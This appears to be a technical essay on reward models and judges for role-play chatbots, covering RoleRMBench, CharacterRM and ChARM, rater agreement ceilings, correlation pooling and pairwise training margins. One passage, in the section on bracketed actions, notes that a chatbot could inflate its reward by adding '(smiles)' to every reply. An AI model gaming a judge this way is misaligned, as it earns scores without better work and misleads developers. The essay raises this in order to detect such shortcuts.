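To check the machine filter, three annotators reviewed 150 pairs that it had rejected. They found factual problems, such as contradictions and broken context, in 136 of them, and considered another 11 unsuitable for other reasons. Only three were potentially usable. At that rate, the filter would have wrongly rejected about six of the 287 pairs it removed.

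The human stage removed far more, about three quarters of the pairs that reached it. Some had invalid labels, since annotators also had to confirm that a reply generated to be worse was in fact worse. Others failed the rule that the better reply must win on at least one quality and lose on none. The remaining pairs are unusually clear cases, so every judge scores higher on them than it would on less clear pairs.

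Suppose a judge is correct on 90% of the 172 surviving pairs but only 55% of the 541 that the annotators removed. Its reported accuracy would be 90%, but its accuracy on all 713 pairs would be about 63%. The real gap is unknown, and many of the rejected pairs may have had no right answer. Still, a judge's accuracy on clear pairs is weak evidence of how it handles close ones.

Close cases are common. When a developer generates several replies from one chatbot and keeps the highest-scoring one, the replies share a writing style and are usually of similar quality, so the judge chooses between the cup and the towel much more often than between the cup and the helpline. A second test set, of pairs that split the raters, would show how much a judge's accuracy drops on close cases. Researchers couldn't treat the majority's choice as the only correct answer there, but they could check whether the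 judge's confidence falls when people disagree.

### Rewriting replies into a common style

The better reply in a RoleRMBench pair usually comes from a novel, a film or a television script, while a language model wrote the worse one. A judge could therefore do well on the test by learning to recognise human writing, without understanding the characters. To prevent this, Ding and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 paraphrase the human-written replies, keeping their meaning, so that both replies in a pair would read like a model's work.

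They report that paraphrasing reduced the "human disagreement rate" from 14.2% to 2.8%. This rate may be the share of cases in which annotators disagreed with the label the researchers had assigned in advance, rather than with each other. They also call it a misjudgement rate, and explain that annotators mistook the intended better reply for the worse one because the human-written lines were sometimes less polished or more densely narrated.

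If the figure measures disagreement among raters, the drop would mean that paraphrasing made their opinions more alike. If it measures disagreement with the assigned label, the drop would mean that raters came to judge the scriptwriter's line as better. Some of the original "misjudgements" may have been genuine preferences for the machine's reply. DeepSeek could also have made the human lines more appealing by polishing them, even without changing their meaning.

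Paraphrasing can also flatten the way a character speaks, which is a large part of what makes them attractive. A novelist might have Mara speak in clipped dialect and leave her sentences unfinished. If a model tidies these up, the pair no longer tests whether a judge can recognise a better voice, only a better idea. It would be safest to report accuracy on both the original and the paraphrased pairs. A judge that did well only on the originals would probably be relying on clues about who wrote them, while one that did well on both would be more convincing.

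### Agreement between raters as a ceiling

When raters disagree about a reply, no model can match them all, so their level of agreement limits how well even a perfect reward model can appear to perform. A correlation of 0.65 with human scores would be excellent if raters barely agree on the quality being scored, but poor if they nearly always agree.

Tang and colleagues provide rare figures on how closely role-play scores agree. They compared the scores that two annotators gave to 100 items, and separately compared human scores with those of RC.Score, a reward model they developed from CharacterRM. RC.Score was not trained on these items. The last column of the table shows the ceiling, estimated from their results.

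| Quality | Two people | RC.Score and people | Estimated ceiling for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.816 | 0.688 | 0.90 |
| Personality | 0.843 | 0.691 | 0.92 |
| Values | 0.739 | 0.683 | 0.86 |
| Background | 0.807 | 0.515 | 0.90 |
| Self-awareness | 0.874 | 0.663 | 0.93 |

The ceiling is higher than the correlation between two people because both of their scores contain individual quirks, while a perfect model would have none. Suppose rater $i$ gives a reply the score $h_i = t + e_i$, where $t$ is the opinion that raters share and $e_i$ is that rater's own deviation. If the deviations are independent and equally large on average, the correlation between two raters is

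$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

A perfect model would predict $t$ exactly, and its correlation with one rater's scores would be $\sqrt{r}$. For values, where $r$ is 0.739, this gives 0.86. Averaging the scores of several raters would raise this maximum, because some of their quirks would cancel out. With two raters it would be about 0.92.

The gap between RC.Score and human agreement is smallest for values and largest for background (the character's time and world). People agree quite well about background, so the low score there is mainly a weakness of the model. With 100 items, these figures are approximate, and the true correlation between the two raters on values could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.82.

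These five qualities don't include attractiveness or empathy. Tang and colleagues describe consistency with a character as a relatively straightforward standard that is easy for people to learn. People probably agree less about whether a character is appealing. Ding and colleagues say that reward models vary most on attractiveness in RoleRMBench and that this mirrors disagreement among annotators, but they give no figure for annotator agreement on attractiveness.

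Tu and colleagues don't report agreement between their raters either, which makes some of their results hard to interpret. CharacterRM's correlation with human scores is 0.879 for persona behaviour but only 0.385 for empathy. The high correlation for behaviour suggests that people's final scores were fairly consistent, because a model can't predict random variation in the scores of replies it hasn't seen. The low correlation for empathy could mean that CharacterRM is bad at judging empathy, that the raters had no stable view of it, or both. The raters' original scores would help to show which.

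Pairwise accuracy has a ceiling too. Suppose that for every pair in a test, 80% of people prefer one reply and 20% prefer the other. A perfect judge would always choose the more popular reply, but if each label came from one randomly chosen person, the judge's accuracy would be only 80%. Two randomly chosen people would agree in only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases. If each label came from a majority vote of three people, the perfect judge's accuracy would rise to about 90%. The same judge can therefore have different accuracies on two test sets just because one used more raters per pair.

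Researchers sometimes report Cronbach's alpha, a different kind of reliability that measures whether scores for related qualities rise and fall together. Wang and colleagues report high values for the scores in *CharacterBox*, between 0.83 and 0.96. But the ceiling depends on whether different people would give the same scores, which alpha doesn't measure. One judge who liked a character and gave it high marks for everything could produce a high alpha, even if everybody else disliked the character.

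### What discussion hides

Discussion between raters, as in CharacterEval, is a good way to correct mistakes. If one rater overlooked a line in Mara's profile about her age, the other can point it out, and both will prefer the new score. Discussion is less useful when the raters have read everything correctly but want different things, as when one gives reply C a 2 because it is cold and the other gives it a 4 because it sounds exactly like Mara.

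If two raters who disagree settle on a score of 3, that score misrepresents both of their opinions and looks the same as a 3 for a bland reply that neither cared about. The score may also depend on who argues better or gives in first.

Discussion also affects later ratings. After several conversations, raters learn what each other will accept, and their scores start to converge. Some of this is useful training in how to apply the scale. But their scores are no longer independent, so they might agree more with each other than either would with a new rater. Researchers should therefore measure agreement before any discussion, ideally with a few raters who never take part in one. Raters could still discuss their scores afterwards, provided the researchers kept the originals.

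Majority voting also hides disagreement between annotators. RoleRMBench gave a pair the same label whether two or all three of its annotators preferred one reply. Publishing the individual votes would let researchers compare a judge's accuracy on unanimous and divided pairs. Five people compared ChARM's chatbot with its rivals, but the published results are averages, so they don't show how often the five disagreed about the same reply.

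### Modelling disagreement

The simplest way to preserve disagreement among raters is to train on vote shares. If three out of five raters prefer reply A to reply B, the target becomes 60% instead of a plain win for A. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the two scores should then differ by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With a unanimous vote, training would keep pushing the scores further apart. Using vote shares stops the model from treating a narrow preference as a certain one, but it still can't distinguish raters with different tastes from raters who are all nearly indifferent.

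A model can make that distinction if it predicts how people's ratings are distributed. For the bland reply, it might predict that nearly everyone will give a 3. For reply C, it might predict many scores of 2 and many of 4. The average is 3 in both cases, but a developer could see that some people like reply C. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, the 2026 work with six experts, takes a step in this direction with a reward model that gives a probability to each quality level instead of a single score. However, a wide spread in these probabilities may mean that people disagree, or just that the model can't predict their ratings precisely. Telling the two apart requires several independent ratings of the same reply.

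A distribution shows that people differ but not who prefers what. For that, the model needs to know something about the rater. Suppose reply B deserves 5 for warmth and 1 for fidelity to Mara, and reply C deserves 1 and 5. Let each user $u$ have a weight $a_u$ between 0 and 1 for how much they care about warmth:

$$\text{score}_u = a_u \times \text{warmth} + (1 - a_u) \times \text{fidelity}$$

A user who came for comfort might have a weight of 0.8, which gives B a score of 4.2 and C a score of 1.8. The scores are reversed for a user who came for the character and has a weight of 0.2. The weights could also raise the maximum achievable accuracy, since some of the apparent noise in pooled ratings comes from predictable differences in taste.

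To estimate the weights, researchers need to know which rater gave which score, and each rater has to judge enough replies to reveal a pattern. CharacterEval, RoleRMBench and ChARM all reduce the judgements on a reply or pair to one label before training or testing. New users have no ratings, so the model would have to start with an average and adjust it as they respond. Differences in strictness are easier to handle than differences in taste. If one rater scores the same replies half a point lower than everyone else, researchers can add the half point back without knowing what that rater enjoys.

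## Training a model to predict ratings

The most direct way to learn from ratings is to train a model to predict the number people gave each reply. CharacterRM is a single model trained this way on all twelve qualities that people rated for CharacterEval.

### From a reply to a score

To score a reply, Tu and colleagues fill in a template with the character's profile, the dialogue so far, the reply and the name of a metric. For Mara, the template would contain her profile, the traveller's remarks about the ferry and the wedding, reply A, and "empathy". They would run the model again with "persona utterance" in place of "empathy" to score how well the same reply suits Mara's way of speaking.

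Since only the metric's name changes, the model has to learn from the ratings what each name means. To score a new quality, such as humour, a developer would have to collect ratings for it and retrain the model. Wang and colleagues consider this the biggest limitation of such reward models, which often need separate training for each type of character or each quality.

The completed template goes into Baichuan2-13B-Base, a Chinese language model with about 13 billion parameters. "Base" means that its developers trained it only to continue text, not to follow instructions. The model divides the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and builds a list of 5,120 numbers for each one. Each list can reflect only its own token and the ones before it, so only the last list can reflect the whole input. CharacterRM adds a small layer that turns this last list into a single number, $z$. The sigmoid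 function from the Bradley-Terry formula then converts $z$ to a score between 0 and 1, $\hat y = \sigma(z)$. Here the function applies to one reply's number instead of the difference between two.

### The target and the penalty

People's ratings run from 1 to 5, so Tu and colleagues divide them by 5 to get targets between 0.2 and 1. The penalty for a prediction is its squared distance from the target. With $s$ for the human rating,

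$$L = \left(\hat y - \frac{s}{5}\right)^2$$

Suppose the raters gave reply A a 4 for empathy, which makes the target 0.8. If the model's output is 0.7, the penalty is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. If the output is 0.4, the error is four times as large and the penalty, 0.16, is sixteen times as large, so the largest errors have the most influence on training.

CharacterRM's output corresponds to a point on the rating scale, unlike a Bradley-Terry score. An output of 0.7 means a predicted rating of 3.5, whatever the character or scene. Outputs below 0.2 don't correspond to any rating, and the model can't predict exactly 5 because the sigmoid never reaches 1.

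Squared error also favors middling scores when the model can't predict a rating. Suppose half of a set of gruff replies get a 2 and half get a 4, and the model can't tell which are which. If it gives them all 0.6, equivalent to a 3, the penalty is 0.04 every time. If it gives them all 0.8, the penalty is 0 for half and 0.16 for the others, an average of 0.08. The middling score has the lower average penalty, even though no rater gave a 3. A middling score from CharacterRM can therefore mean that the reply is mediocre or that the model couldn't predict its rating.

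### Adjusting the base model

Retraining all 13 billion parameters would take a lot of memory. Tu and colleagues instead used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains small additions to them. A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix $W$, LoRA trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, and the model then uses

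$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank, $r$, is the number of rows in $A$ and columns in $B$. CharacterRM uses a rank of 32 and an $\alpha$ of 16, so it multiplies the addition by 16/32, or one half. A square matrix with 5,120 rows and columns contains about 26 million numbers, but at this rank $A$ and $B$ together contain only about 328,000.

Tu and colleagues added these matrices only to the model's attention layers, through which each token takes in information from earlier ones. They adapted both the part of each layer that selects the information (W_pack) and the part that combines it (o_proj). The added matrices contain about 39 million numbers across Baichuan2-13B's 40 attention layers, or 0.3% of the model. CharacterRM therefore gets nearly all its language ability from Baichuan, and the additions adapt it to the raters' standards.

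The remaining settings are fairly ordinary, apart from the number of passes:

| Setting | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | How far the parameters move at each step |
| Batch size | 8 | Rated replies per step |
| Dropout | 0.05 | Share of the inputs to the additions that training randomly blanks out, to discourage memorising |
| Epochs | 5 | Passes through the training data |
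| Number format | bfloat16 | Each number takes up two bytes |

Training for five passes over the data, rather than the usual one, makes it easier for the model to memorise the examples. LoRA reduces that risk, but 39 million adjustable numbers are still plenty for memorising thousands of ratings.

The finished model is publicly available on the page *BaichuanCharRM*, by morecry, the account that also hosts CharacterEval's code. Its three files total about 26.5 gigabytes. Tu and colleagues added the model's training data to their code repository in November 2024.

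### Agreement with people

Tu and colleagues compared CharacterRM with GPT-4 as a prompted judge. Their published guide for raters describes each metric and gives an example with the highest score and one with the lowest. They tested GPT-4 with one, two and three of these examples to show it what the raters wanted, whereas they trained CharacterRM on 6,811 dialogue contexts. The table gives each judge's Pearson correlation with the human ratings.

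| Metric | CharacterRM | GPT-4, one example | GPT-4, two examples | GPT-4, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.613 | 0.475 | 0.571 | 0.560 |
| Coherency | 0.607 | 0.493 | 0.577 | 0.604 |
| Consistency | 0.573 | 0.563 | 0.484 | 0.483 |
| Knowledge exposure | 0.509 | 0.241 | 0.332 | 0.407 |
| Knowledge accuracy | 0.336 | 0.239 | 0.182 | 0.187 |
| Knowledge hallucination | 0.411 | 0.377 | 0.380 | 0.332 |
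| Persona behaviour | 0.879 | 0.253 | 0.305 | 0.244 |
| Persona utterance | 0.472 | 0.394 | 0.432 | 0.563 |
| Human-likeness | 0.497 | 0.271 | 0.308 | 0.318 |
| Communication skills | 0.686 | 0.489 | 0.350 | 0.371 |
| Expression diversity | 0.765 | 0.209 | 0.298 | 0.301 |
| Empathy | 0.385 | 0.407 | 0.403 | 0.371 |
| Overall figure | 0.631 | 0.362 | 0.385 | 0.375 |

This version of GPT-4 was a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched on 6 November 2023, as Crouse (2023) reported in *OpenAI DevDay*. OpenAI shut down the preview on 26 March 2026, according to the company's *Deprecations* page. Researchers can still run CharacterRM on new replies, but they can't repeat the GPT-4 half of the comparison through OpenAI's standard service. The results also don't show how CharacterRM would compare with a current general model.

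CharacterRM beats GPT-4's best result on all twelve metrics except empathy and persona utterance. Some of the margins are tiny, such as 0.607 against 0.604 for coherency. The large ones are in persona behaviour and expression diversity. Without those two metrics, CharacterRM's average correlation is 0.51 and GPT-4's with three examples is 0.42, so the lead is about half what it is across all twelve.

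Tu and colleagues expect GPT-4 to improve with more examples, and object mainly to the cost. Their figures only weakly support the expected improvement. With three examples instead of one, GPT-4 improved on six metrics and got worse on the other six. Its correlation for persona utterance rose the most, from 0.394 to 0.563, perhaps because a sample of speech is more informative than a description of it. Its correlation for communication skills fell from 0.489 to 0.371.

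On empathy, CharacterRM's 0.385 and GPT-4's best result of 0.407 are effectively tied, because chance could easily shift either figure by 0.05 even if the comparison covered 1,000 replies. Training on the raters' own scores gave CharacterRM no visible advantage over a general model that had seen only one example.

A correlation of 0.385 is also low for a judge that has to choose between replies. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the chance of ordering two randomly chosen replies as people did would be

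$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

This gives about 63% for empathy and about 84% for persona behaviour. The two replies in a random pair usually come from different scenes, and replies to the same scene may be harder to tell apart. The *RoleRMBench Leaderboard* reports that CharacterRM later scored 55.9% on the attractiveness pairs in RoleRMBench, where both replies are to the same scene.

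### Why the overall figure is higher than the average

CharacterRM's twelve correlations average about 0.56, but its overall figure is 0.631, so that figure isn't a plain average. Tu and colleagues don't define "overall", but they most likely pooled the scores for all the metrics and calculated one correlation. A pooled correlation can be higher just because a model gives higher scores on the metrics that people usually rate higher.

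Suppose people rated four replies 3, 4, 4 and 5 for coherency, and another four 1, 2, 2 and 3 for knowledge exposure. A model whose only input is the metric's name could give every reply 4 for coherency and 2 for knowledge exposure. Across all eight ratings, its scores would have a correlation of 0.82 with the human ratings, but they couldn't help anybody choose between replies because they never vary within either metric.

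The covariance, the top half of the correlation formula, splits into two parts that show where this comes from. With $k$ for the metric, $h$ for the human ratings, $m$ for the model's scores and bars for each metric's averages,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, m) = \mathrm{Cov}(\bar h_k, \bar m_k) + \mathrm{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}(h, m \mid k)\right]$$

The first part measures whether the model predicts each metric's typical rating, and the second measures whether it predicts how ratings differ between replies on the same metric. The imaginary model's 0.82 comes entirely from the first part.

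Average scores seem to differ widely between CharacterEval's metrics. Across the 15 chatbots that Tu and colleagues tested, CharacterRM's scores average 3.74 for coherency and 1.87 for knowledge exposure. The raters' own averages are probably also far apart, because training with squared error pulls a model's average score towards the average of its training ratings. GPT-4, given two examples, scored the same chatbots 4.66 for coherency and 4.48 for knowledge exposure, apparently without adjusting for how much more harshly these raters scored knowledge.

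This would explain why pooling raises CharacterRM's figure but not GPT-4's. With one, two and three examples, GPT-4's correlations average 0.37, 0.39 and 0.40, and its overall figures are no higher. Alternatively, Tu and colleagues may have averaged the correlations, weighting each metric by its number of replies. If persona behaviour and expression diversity had the most replies, that would raise CharacterRM's figure and lower GPT-4's. Either way, the correlations for individual metrics are a better guide to how well CharacterRM judges replies than its overall figure.

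Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, measured how much pooling can inflate a machine translation scorer's correlation with human scores. They included a scorer that was given only the sentence to be translated, not the translation. It could learn which sentences are hard to translate, but it gave every translation of a sentence the same score. Its pooled correlation was 0.262, compared with 0.149 for BLEU, which does use the translations. When they compared only translations of the same sentence, the scorer's correlation was 0.

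The same problem can arise within a single metric. If every chatbot shows more empathy in Mara's storm than in a quarrel over a bill, a model can achieve a decent correlation for empathy just by recognising the scene. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a large effect of this kind in ordinary chatbot conversations. GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores overall but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Choosing the reply GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect judge would have given.

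CharacterRM's 0.385 for empathy may therefore overstate how well it would choose between replies A, B and C. Calculating a separate correlation for each scene and averaging them would address this, but a scene may have only a handful of replies, which makes each correlation very noisy. Dilanni and Deutsch instead correlate the differences between replies in the same scene. If people rate reply A 4 and reply C 2, and the model gives them 0.7 and 0.5, the human difference is 2 and the model's is 0.2. They calculate one correlation across the differences from all scenes, so each scene's usual level cancels out and there is no need for a reliable correlation within each scene.

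The method of calculating the correlation can also change which judge looks best. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024), a study of automatic scorers for generated text, found that any two methods ranked the scorers differently. The rankings differed more when the methods also grouped the scores differently.

### Bracketed actions as a shortcut

CharacterRM's highest correlations are for persona behaviour (0.879) and expression diversity (0.765). Both metrics cover the character's actions, which normally appear in brackets. If raters gave low scores to replies without a bracketed action, CharacterRM could predict many of their scores just by detecting brackets.

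That alone could produce a very high correlation. Suppose half of the replies have no bracketed action and get a 1 for behaviour, and the other half are evenly divided between scores of 2, 3 and 4. A program that outputs 1 when it finds brackets and 0 otherwise would have a correlation of 0.87 with the ratings. It would give reply C, in which Mara doesn't look up, the same score as a reply in which she giggles and turns a cartwheel.

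GPT-4's results fit this explanation. Its best correlations for the same two metrics are only about 0.30, as they might be if its scores didn't reflect how much the raters cared about brackets. It also gave the 15 chatbots an average of 4.59 for persona behaviour, compared with 2.63 from CharacterRM, but this is weak evidence because GPT-4 gave higher scores on every metric. Other explanations for CharacterRM's success are more favourable to it. People may agree more about actions than about feelings, which would make their ratings easier to predict, and CharacterRM may have learned which actions suit which characters.

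Looking for brackets may also be reasonable, because a reply without any action gives the reader no behaviour to enjoy and may deserve its low score. But if the judge can't tell a good action from a bad one, a chatbot could raise its score by adding "(smiles)" to every reply.

The answer also affects current research. *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation* (2026) uses CharacterRM as a judge and repeats the definition of persona behaviour that mentions brackets. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) also gets its CharacterEval scores from that benchmark's reward model.

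Researchers could test the idea in three steps:

1. Use the released ratings to calculate how well the mere presence of brackets predicts the human scores for persona behaviour. This doesn't require CharacterRM at all. A correlation near 0.88 would mean that the shortcut is sufficient, though not that CharacterRM takes it.
2. Collect ratings for new replies that all contain a bracketed action, and compare them with CharacterRM's scores. If the correlation stays high, the model must be using more than the brackets. It would probably fall a little in any case, because the replies would differ less.
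3. Edit the brackets in otherwise identical replies, and have both CharacterRM and new raters score every version.

For the third step, reply A could appear in five versions:

- the original, in which Mara sets a second cup on the table
- one with no action
- one with a bland action, such as "(pauses)"
- one with an action that doesn't suit her, such as "(giggles and turns a cartwheel)"
- one with the original action written as an ordinary sentence, without brackets

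People would presumably score the cartwheel much lower than the cup and hardly care about the missing brackets. If CharacterRM scored the cartwheel as highly as the cup but scored the reply lower without the brackets, it would be responding mainly to punctuation.

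## Training a model on comparisons between replies

The Bradley-Terry formula compares two replies at a time, so researchers have to turn a ranking of five replies into pairs before a model can learn from it. They choose which pairs to use and can make some count more than others. Ding and colleagues studied the choice of pairs when they trained RoleRM. Fang and colleagues developed ChARM's margin to set how strongly a model should learn from each pair.

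### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Suppose a rater ranks five of Mara's replies from best to worst: the cup, the towel, the curt reply about ferries, the helpline answer and the lecture. Ding and colleagues tried three ways of splitting such a ranking:

- Neighbours only: each reply beats the one directly below it, so the cup beats the towel, the towel beats the curt reply, and so on.
- Best and worst: the cup beats the other four, and the three replies in the middle each beat the lecture.
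- All pairs: every reply beats every reply below it.

They applied each method to rankings from about 35,000 conversations.

| Method | Pairs per ranking | Pairs in the dataset | Average appearances per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours only | 4 | about 140,000 | 1.6 |
| Best and worst | 7 | about 220,000 | 2.8 |
| All pairs | 10 | about 290,000 | 4 |

With 35,000 complete rankings, the second and third methods would give 245,000 and 350,000 pairs. Ding and colleagues don't explain the shortfall.

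Training on all ten pairs instead of only the four neighbour pairs made a large difference, even though the other six add no human judgement that wasn't already in the ranking. If the cup beats the towel and the towel beats the curt reply, the cup should also beat the curt reply, so the four neighbour pairs imply the rest.

### Why neighbour pairs trained badly

Ding and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each set of pairs, using the same settings and starting each time from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters. The model trained on neighbour pairs didn't stabilise, and it often put replies that were far apart in the ranking in contradictory orders. The researchers think this happened because neighbouring replies tend to be close in quality, so the pairs give the model only weak and inconsistent signals.

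Some arithmetic shows how weak. For each pair, training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by an amount proportional to

$$1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where $r_w$ is the winner's score and $r_l$ the loser's. This is the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. If all five replies start with equal scores, the push from every pair is 0.5. Adding up the pushes on each reply gives these totals:

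| Reply | Neighbours only | Best and worst | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | +0.5 | +2 | +2 |
| Towel | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Curt reply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpline answer | 0 | 0 | -1 |
| Lecture | -0.5 | -2 | -2 |

With neighbour pairs, the towel's loss to the cup cancels its win over the curt reply. The middle replies separate only later, when the scores of the best and worst replies have moved enough that the pushes no longer balance. Training on all pairs puts the five replies in the right order from the first step. Cancellation can't fully explain why neighbour pairs trained worse, because the best-and-worst method also leaves the middle replies at zero and trained much better. That method does push the best and worst replies four times as hard as neighbour pairs do, with less than twice as many pairs.

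Labelling mistakes also do more damage with neighbour pairs. Raters are most likely to hesitate over the middle of a ranking. If they put the curt reply above the helpline answer when most people would do the reverse, one of the four neighbour pairs is wrong, compared with one in ten when all pairs are used. The best-and-worst method doesn't use that comparison.

The models didn't get equal amounts of training, which complicates the experiment. RoleRM trained on 256 pairs per step, so one pass takes about 550 steps with neighbour pairs and about 1,130 with all pairs. A shorter run could explain slow progress, but not the instability. Training on 140,000 pairs sampled at random from all 290,000 would separate the effect of the method from that of the number of pairs.

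The other two methods had milder problems. With best-and-worst pairs, accuracy improved early and then went up and down. Ding and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to a limited set of very clear contrasts. With all pairs, accuracy rose steadily for two passes through the data and fell slightly in the third. They attribute the fall to noisy labels, but repetition may also have contributed, because by the end of the third pass the model had been trained on each reply about 12 times. They trained the final RoleRM for two passes.

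### Cleaner labels and more data

Ding and colleagues then used majority votes and a second check to remove uncertain cases, and retrained the best-and-worst and all-pairs models. Both became more accurate and more stable. The all-pairs model learned faster and kept its accuracy, while the best-and-worst model still fluctuated but no longer declined. Filtering left about 205,000 human-labelled pairs, so it removed about 29% of the data if they started from all 290,000.

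The all-pairs model improved again when researchers added back the uncertain cases that experts had settled by rechecking the best and worst replies. But this made the training set larger as well as cleaner, so the improvement may not come entirely from the experts' agreement.

Finally, they retrained RoleRM from scratch on a larger mixture:

| Data | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pairs from their own human rankings | about 205,000 |
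| Samples from existing role-play datasets | 50,000 |
| Skywork's general preference data | 80,000 |
| A sample of the Tulu 3 preference mixture | 20,000 |
| HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated assistant replies | 6,500 |

The general preference data at the bottom of the table makes up about 29% of the total and consists of comparisons between assistants' answers, which have little or nothing to do with fictional characters. Ding and colleagues kept a HelpSteer2 pair only if the same reply won on all five ratings.

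The retrained model improved on all seven of RoleRMBench's tasks, most of all on narrative, scene transition and attractiveness. Ding and colleagues conclude that consistent, high-quality labels matter more than whether the data is about subjective questions. That is plausible, because a reply that ignores the question or contradicts itself is bad both in role-play and from an ordinary assistant. But they added the role-play samples and the general data together, so it is unclear which helped. Many of the role-play samples also came from datasets with only one reply per context, so Ding and colleagues had to produce the competing replies themselves, as they did for much of RoleRMBench. Some of the improvement could therefore come from training on pairs made the same way as the test pairs.

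### Clear wins and near ties

Ding and colleagues call their approach Continuous Implicit Preferences because they want a ranking to capture degrees of preference, not just wins and losses. But each pair records only which reply ranked higher. The cup's win over the lecture therefore looks the same as its win over the towel, although nearly every reader would prefer the cup to the lecture and many would prefer the towel to the cup.

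The Bradley-Terry loss can't make up for this, because it depends on the model's current scores and on which reply won, but not on how clearly it won. If the model scores the cup reply 0.4 above both the towel reply and the lecture, and the cup reply wins both comparisons, the loss is 0.51 for each pair and the gradient on the score gap has size 0.40 for each.

The loss also keeps falling as the winner's lead grows, from 0.13 at 2 points to 0.02 at 4 points, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. This does no harm with the lecture, which has real faults to learn from. But the cup and the towel are both good replies, and the model may widen the gap between them by learning an accidental difference, such as the word "bride". Fang and colleagues similarly argue that a model overfits when it learns from every pair in the same way and some labels are noisy.

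A common remedy is to subtract a margin $m$ from the gap, which makes the loss $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$. A larger margin means the winner needs a bigger lead to achieve the same loss, so developers can set large margins for clear wins and small ones for near ties. They usually get the margins by asking raters how much better the winner is, which makes labelling more expensive. A ranking provides a rough substitute, since the cup is four places above the lecture and only one above the towel. However, places are a poor measure of the difference in quality when the top two replies are excellent and the other three are dreadful.

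### How ChARM calculates its margin

Fang and colleagues get the margin from the reward model itself. ChARM starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with about seven billion parameters. It keeps the part that predicts the next word and adds a part that produces a score, so the same network can score a reply and calculate how likely it would have been to write it. Fang and colleagues hypothesize that a model that would have written something like the preferred reply can play the character, and so can judge other attempts.

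Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of replies that the preferred reply came from, $\pi_l$ the distribution that the rejected reply came from, and $\pi_\theta$ the reward model's own distribution. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, measures how far a distribution $q$ is from $p$, and is zero when they are identical. The margin is the difference between two such distances:

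$$M = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_l \,\|\, \pi_\theta) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_w \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

It is large when the model writes like the preferred reply and unlike the rejected one. Any KL divergence equals a cross-entropy minus an entropy, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = H(p, q) - H(p)$, so

$$M = H(\pi_l, \pi_\theta) - H(\pi_w, \pi_\theta) + \left[H(\pi_w) - H(\pi_l)\right]$$

The part in square brackets doesn't depend on the model, and Fang and colleagues drop it. They have only one reply from each distribution, so each cross-entropy becomes the ordinary language-modelling loss on that reply, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}(y) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the context and $y_t$ is the reply's token number $t$. This leaves

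$$M = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}(y_l) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}(y_w)$$

The margin $M$ is the loss on the rejected reply minus the loss on the chosen one, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen reply's probability to the rejected reply's. An $M$ of 0.3 means that the model was about 1.35 times as likely to write the chosen reply as the rejected one.

Dropping the bracketed term affects training because $M$ goes inside a sigmoid, where a constant that differs from pair to pair changes how much the model learns from each. It would be harmless if the aim were only to minimise $M$. Length is a bigger concern, because the formula adds up the loss over all the tokens, which gives long replies large losses. If each token adds about 2 to the loss, and the lecture has 200 tokens while the cup has 30, $M$ is 340, far larger than any realistic difference in scores. Dividing each loss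 by the number of tokens, which training software commonly does, would keep $M$ small.

The full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - M) + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.01. The second term gives the model continued practice at writing dialogue, presumably on the preferred replies. Without this practice, learning to score would gradually damage the network's ability to predict words, and $M$ would turn into noise. Fang and colleagues tested this by removing the term. Accuracy fell from 68.6% to 65.0% for knowledge consistency and from 66.4% to 61.5% for attractiveness.

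Another problem with the formula is that $M$ depends on the model's parameters, and lowering $M$ lowers the loss. If training can adjust $M$, it can reduce the loss by making preferred replies less likely and rejected ones more likely, which is the opposite of learning to play the character. With a score gap of 0.4 and an $M$ of 0.3, the pull in that direction is about 47 times as strong as the language-modelling term. The method makes sense only if the program treats $M$ as fixed at each step, which takes one instruction that the formula doesn't show.

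### A worked example

The table shows how the margin affects the loss and how strongly training pushes the two scores apart when the preferred reply scores 0.4 higher than the rejected one.

| $M$ | Which reply the model was likelier to write | $r_w - r_l - M$ | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | The preferred one | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 0 | Neither | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| -0.3 | The rejected one | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

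The model learns about 18% more from a pair than under plain Bradley-Terry training when the network's language side matches the raters' preference, and about 17% less when it doesn't. Even with the margin, training keeps pushing the model to widen the gap between the two replies' scores. To bring the loss down to 0.1, the gap has to reach 2.55 when the language side matches the raters, 1.95 when it doesn't, and 2.25 under plain Bradley-Terry.

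$M$ measures how far the language model's probabilities agree with the label, not how closely people were divided. The replies about the cup and the towel might differ a lot in probability because one contains a rare phrase, and two replies of very different quality might be equally probable.

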